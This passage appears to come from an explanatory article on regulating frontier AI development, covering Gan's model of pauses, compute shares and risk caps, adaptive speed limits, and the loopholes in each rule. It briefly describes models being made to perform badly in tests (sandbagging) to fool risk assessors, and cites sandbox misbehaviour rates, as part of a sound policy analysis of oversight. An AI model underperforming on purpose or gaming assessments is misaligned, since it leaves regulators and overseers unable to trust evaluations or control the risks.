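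Gan compares the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Depending on the assumption, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe by as much as 74 percentage points or raises it by as much as 24. Minimum shares of computing power lower it by 15 to 71 points, and a pause that moves capability researchers' chips to safety lowers it by 21 to 68. These rules are more dependable because they start safety research early, whereas the ceiling has no effect until the hazard reaches it, which takes 13 months in the basic scenario.

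If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares also raise the chance of catastrophe, by 5.4 points. A minimum age for research models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay it causes comes late, when the models in operation are already very dangerous.

A year-long pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points even when nobody learns anything, because the company accumulates chips while it waits and then moves through the most dangerous levels faster. Gan warns that this result depends on each step being equally dangerous at any speed. The AI Futures Project fears that stockpiling chips could instead increase the danger, at least if an international agreement collapses, because companies with huge stocks of unused chips could then advance too fast for anyone to control.

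### Inputs that nobody has measured

Gan calls the scenario's numbers judgements, not estimates. Nobody has measured safety productivity in units of hazard, so Gan infers a value from the AI Futures Project's guess that a risk cap would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause and calculates that it would have this effect if a month of safety research at the usual share removed 8.3% of all later hazard.

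That answer is very sensitive to the guess. If the group had written 50% instead of 40%, the same calculation would have put the productivity of safety research about 30% lower, and with 60%, nearly 60% lower. By comparison, Gan's two promises are impossible to keep together below a productivity of 0.57, and learn-then-replay keeps both at 0.69, a difference of only 0.12.

Many people would also dispute the 75%. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting figure leaves Gan's thresholds unchanged only because the ceiling falls in the same proportion. If full speed carried a 10% risk and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the company would need about six months of full safety effort instead of 17.

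Existing test results are a poor substitute for these guesses, because halving the rate of misbehaviour in a test doesn't necessarily halve the chance of a catastrophe. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, the rate fell from 39% for Claude Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. That is about 3.7 halvings in at most seven months, or one every two months, which is faster than Gan's company manages with all its chips.

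Even without trustworthy inputs, a regulator can use Gan's formulas to check whether a set of promises is consistent. A government that announced a strict ceiling and a short delay would have to say how productive it thinks safety research is, and others could challenge that estimate.

### Speed limits that adapt

Gan's regulator has to commit to a rule before it knows how productive safety research is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that adjusts its rule as it learns about the technology's dangers. The regulator can learn by doing, as companies scale up the technology and people see what happens, or by waiting, as time alone reveals dangers. In the model, learning by doing is risky because scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits.

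An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the technology may have advanced at each date. If ℓ is the company's level at date t and ℓ̄ is the cap for that date, the company pays nothing as long as

ℓ ≤ ℓ̄

and faces a prohibitive penalty otherwise. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it has learned so far. For example, it might allow a capability score of 100 in the spring and 110 in the summer if tests reveal no serious danger, but keep the cap at 100 if they do.

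The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about harm to others or gains more than its share from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns and however far its interests diverge from society's in these ways. Roughly, the limit keeps the company from going too fast. If the company goes slower than the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, and since it is less cautious than society, society should want it to slow down too. A tax on capability would not have this advantage, because the company might hold back a safe technology just to avoid the tax.

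They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, no other rule with this guarantee is time-consistent. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to replace it later with one that is clearly better. This property is attractive because several developers have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, though it can't protect a rule from an election or a lobbying campaign.

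The proof assumes that the regulator can place a technology on a scale and learn about its dangers, both of which are difficult for AI. It also assumes that the regulator starts from reasonable beliefs. A regulator that badly underestimates the danger will set the caps too high, and the guarantee holds only relative to those beliefs. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result also holds when waiting gives people time to make the technology safer, at a rate that falls as the technology advances. Someone would have to estimate that rate too, which raises the same problem as estimating Gan's safety productivity.

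### What a rule would have to observe

In Gan's terms, whether to deploy a model depends on its state hazard, after allowing for safety knowledge. Whether to use it to build a successor also depends on the step hazard. A rule that applied only to public releases would miss the step hazard, because a company could keep its best model for its own researchers. Of the federal bills now before Congress, only the SAFE AI Act explicitly covers internal use.

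Inspectors can't observe either hazard directly, so most of the proposed rules rely on something easier to check. The table shows what inspectors would have to observe, taken from Gan's list, and ways to evade each rule, most of which the AI Futures Project mentions.

| Rule | What inspectors have to observe | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | That no computing power trains or improves models | Stockpile training data for the day the pause ends |
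| Minimum shares | How the company uses its chips, and whether it published the safety work | Sell access to a partner that sends back training data |
| Minimum age of research models | Which model worked on each piece of AI research | Describe the research as testing or monitoring, if those are exempt |
| Risk cap | The risk itself, as assessors estimate it | Make models perform badly in tests, or put pressure on the assessors |

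The AI Futures Project would close the loophole for partners by forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Gan points out another weakness of minimum shares, which is that a company can build more data centres. If its computing power doubles every six months, a 5% share for capability research will be as large after 20 months as a 50% share was at the start. A limit on the absolute amount would prevent this, but the regulator would have to keep adjusting it as algorithms became more efficient.

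Sandbagging means making a model perform badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect it by briefly training the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of sandbagging. These methods require access to the model and to internal records. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive asks for a law requiring this of every frontier developer.

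The risk cap most directly measures what people care about, but it depends most on judgement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies will try to convince assessors that their models are safe, and that a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Minimum shares are harder to abuse because they apply equally to everyone and anyone with access to the records can check them.

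Even honest assessors may disagree widely, so the method of combining their estimates matters. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk for the next month at 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%. The average, 1.3%, exceeds a cap of 1%, but the median, 0.8%, meets it. The AI Futures Project suggests a weighted average. With equal weights, the company could meet the cap without making its models any safer, by persuading just the most worried assessor to lower the 3% estimate to 1.9%.
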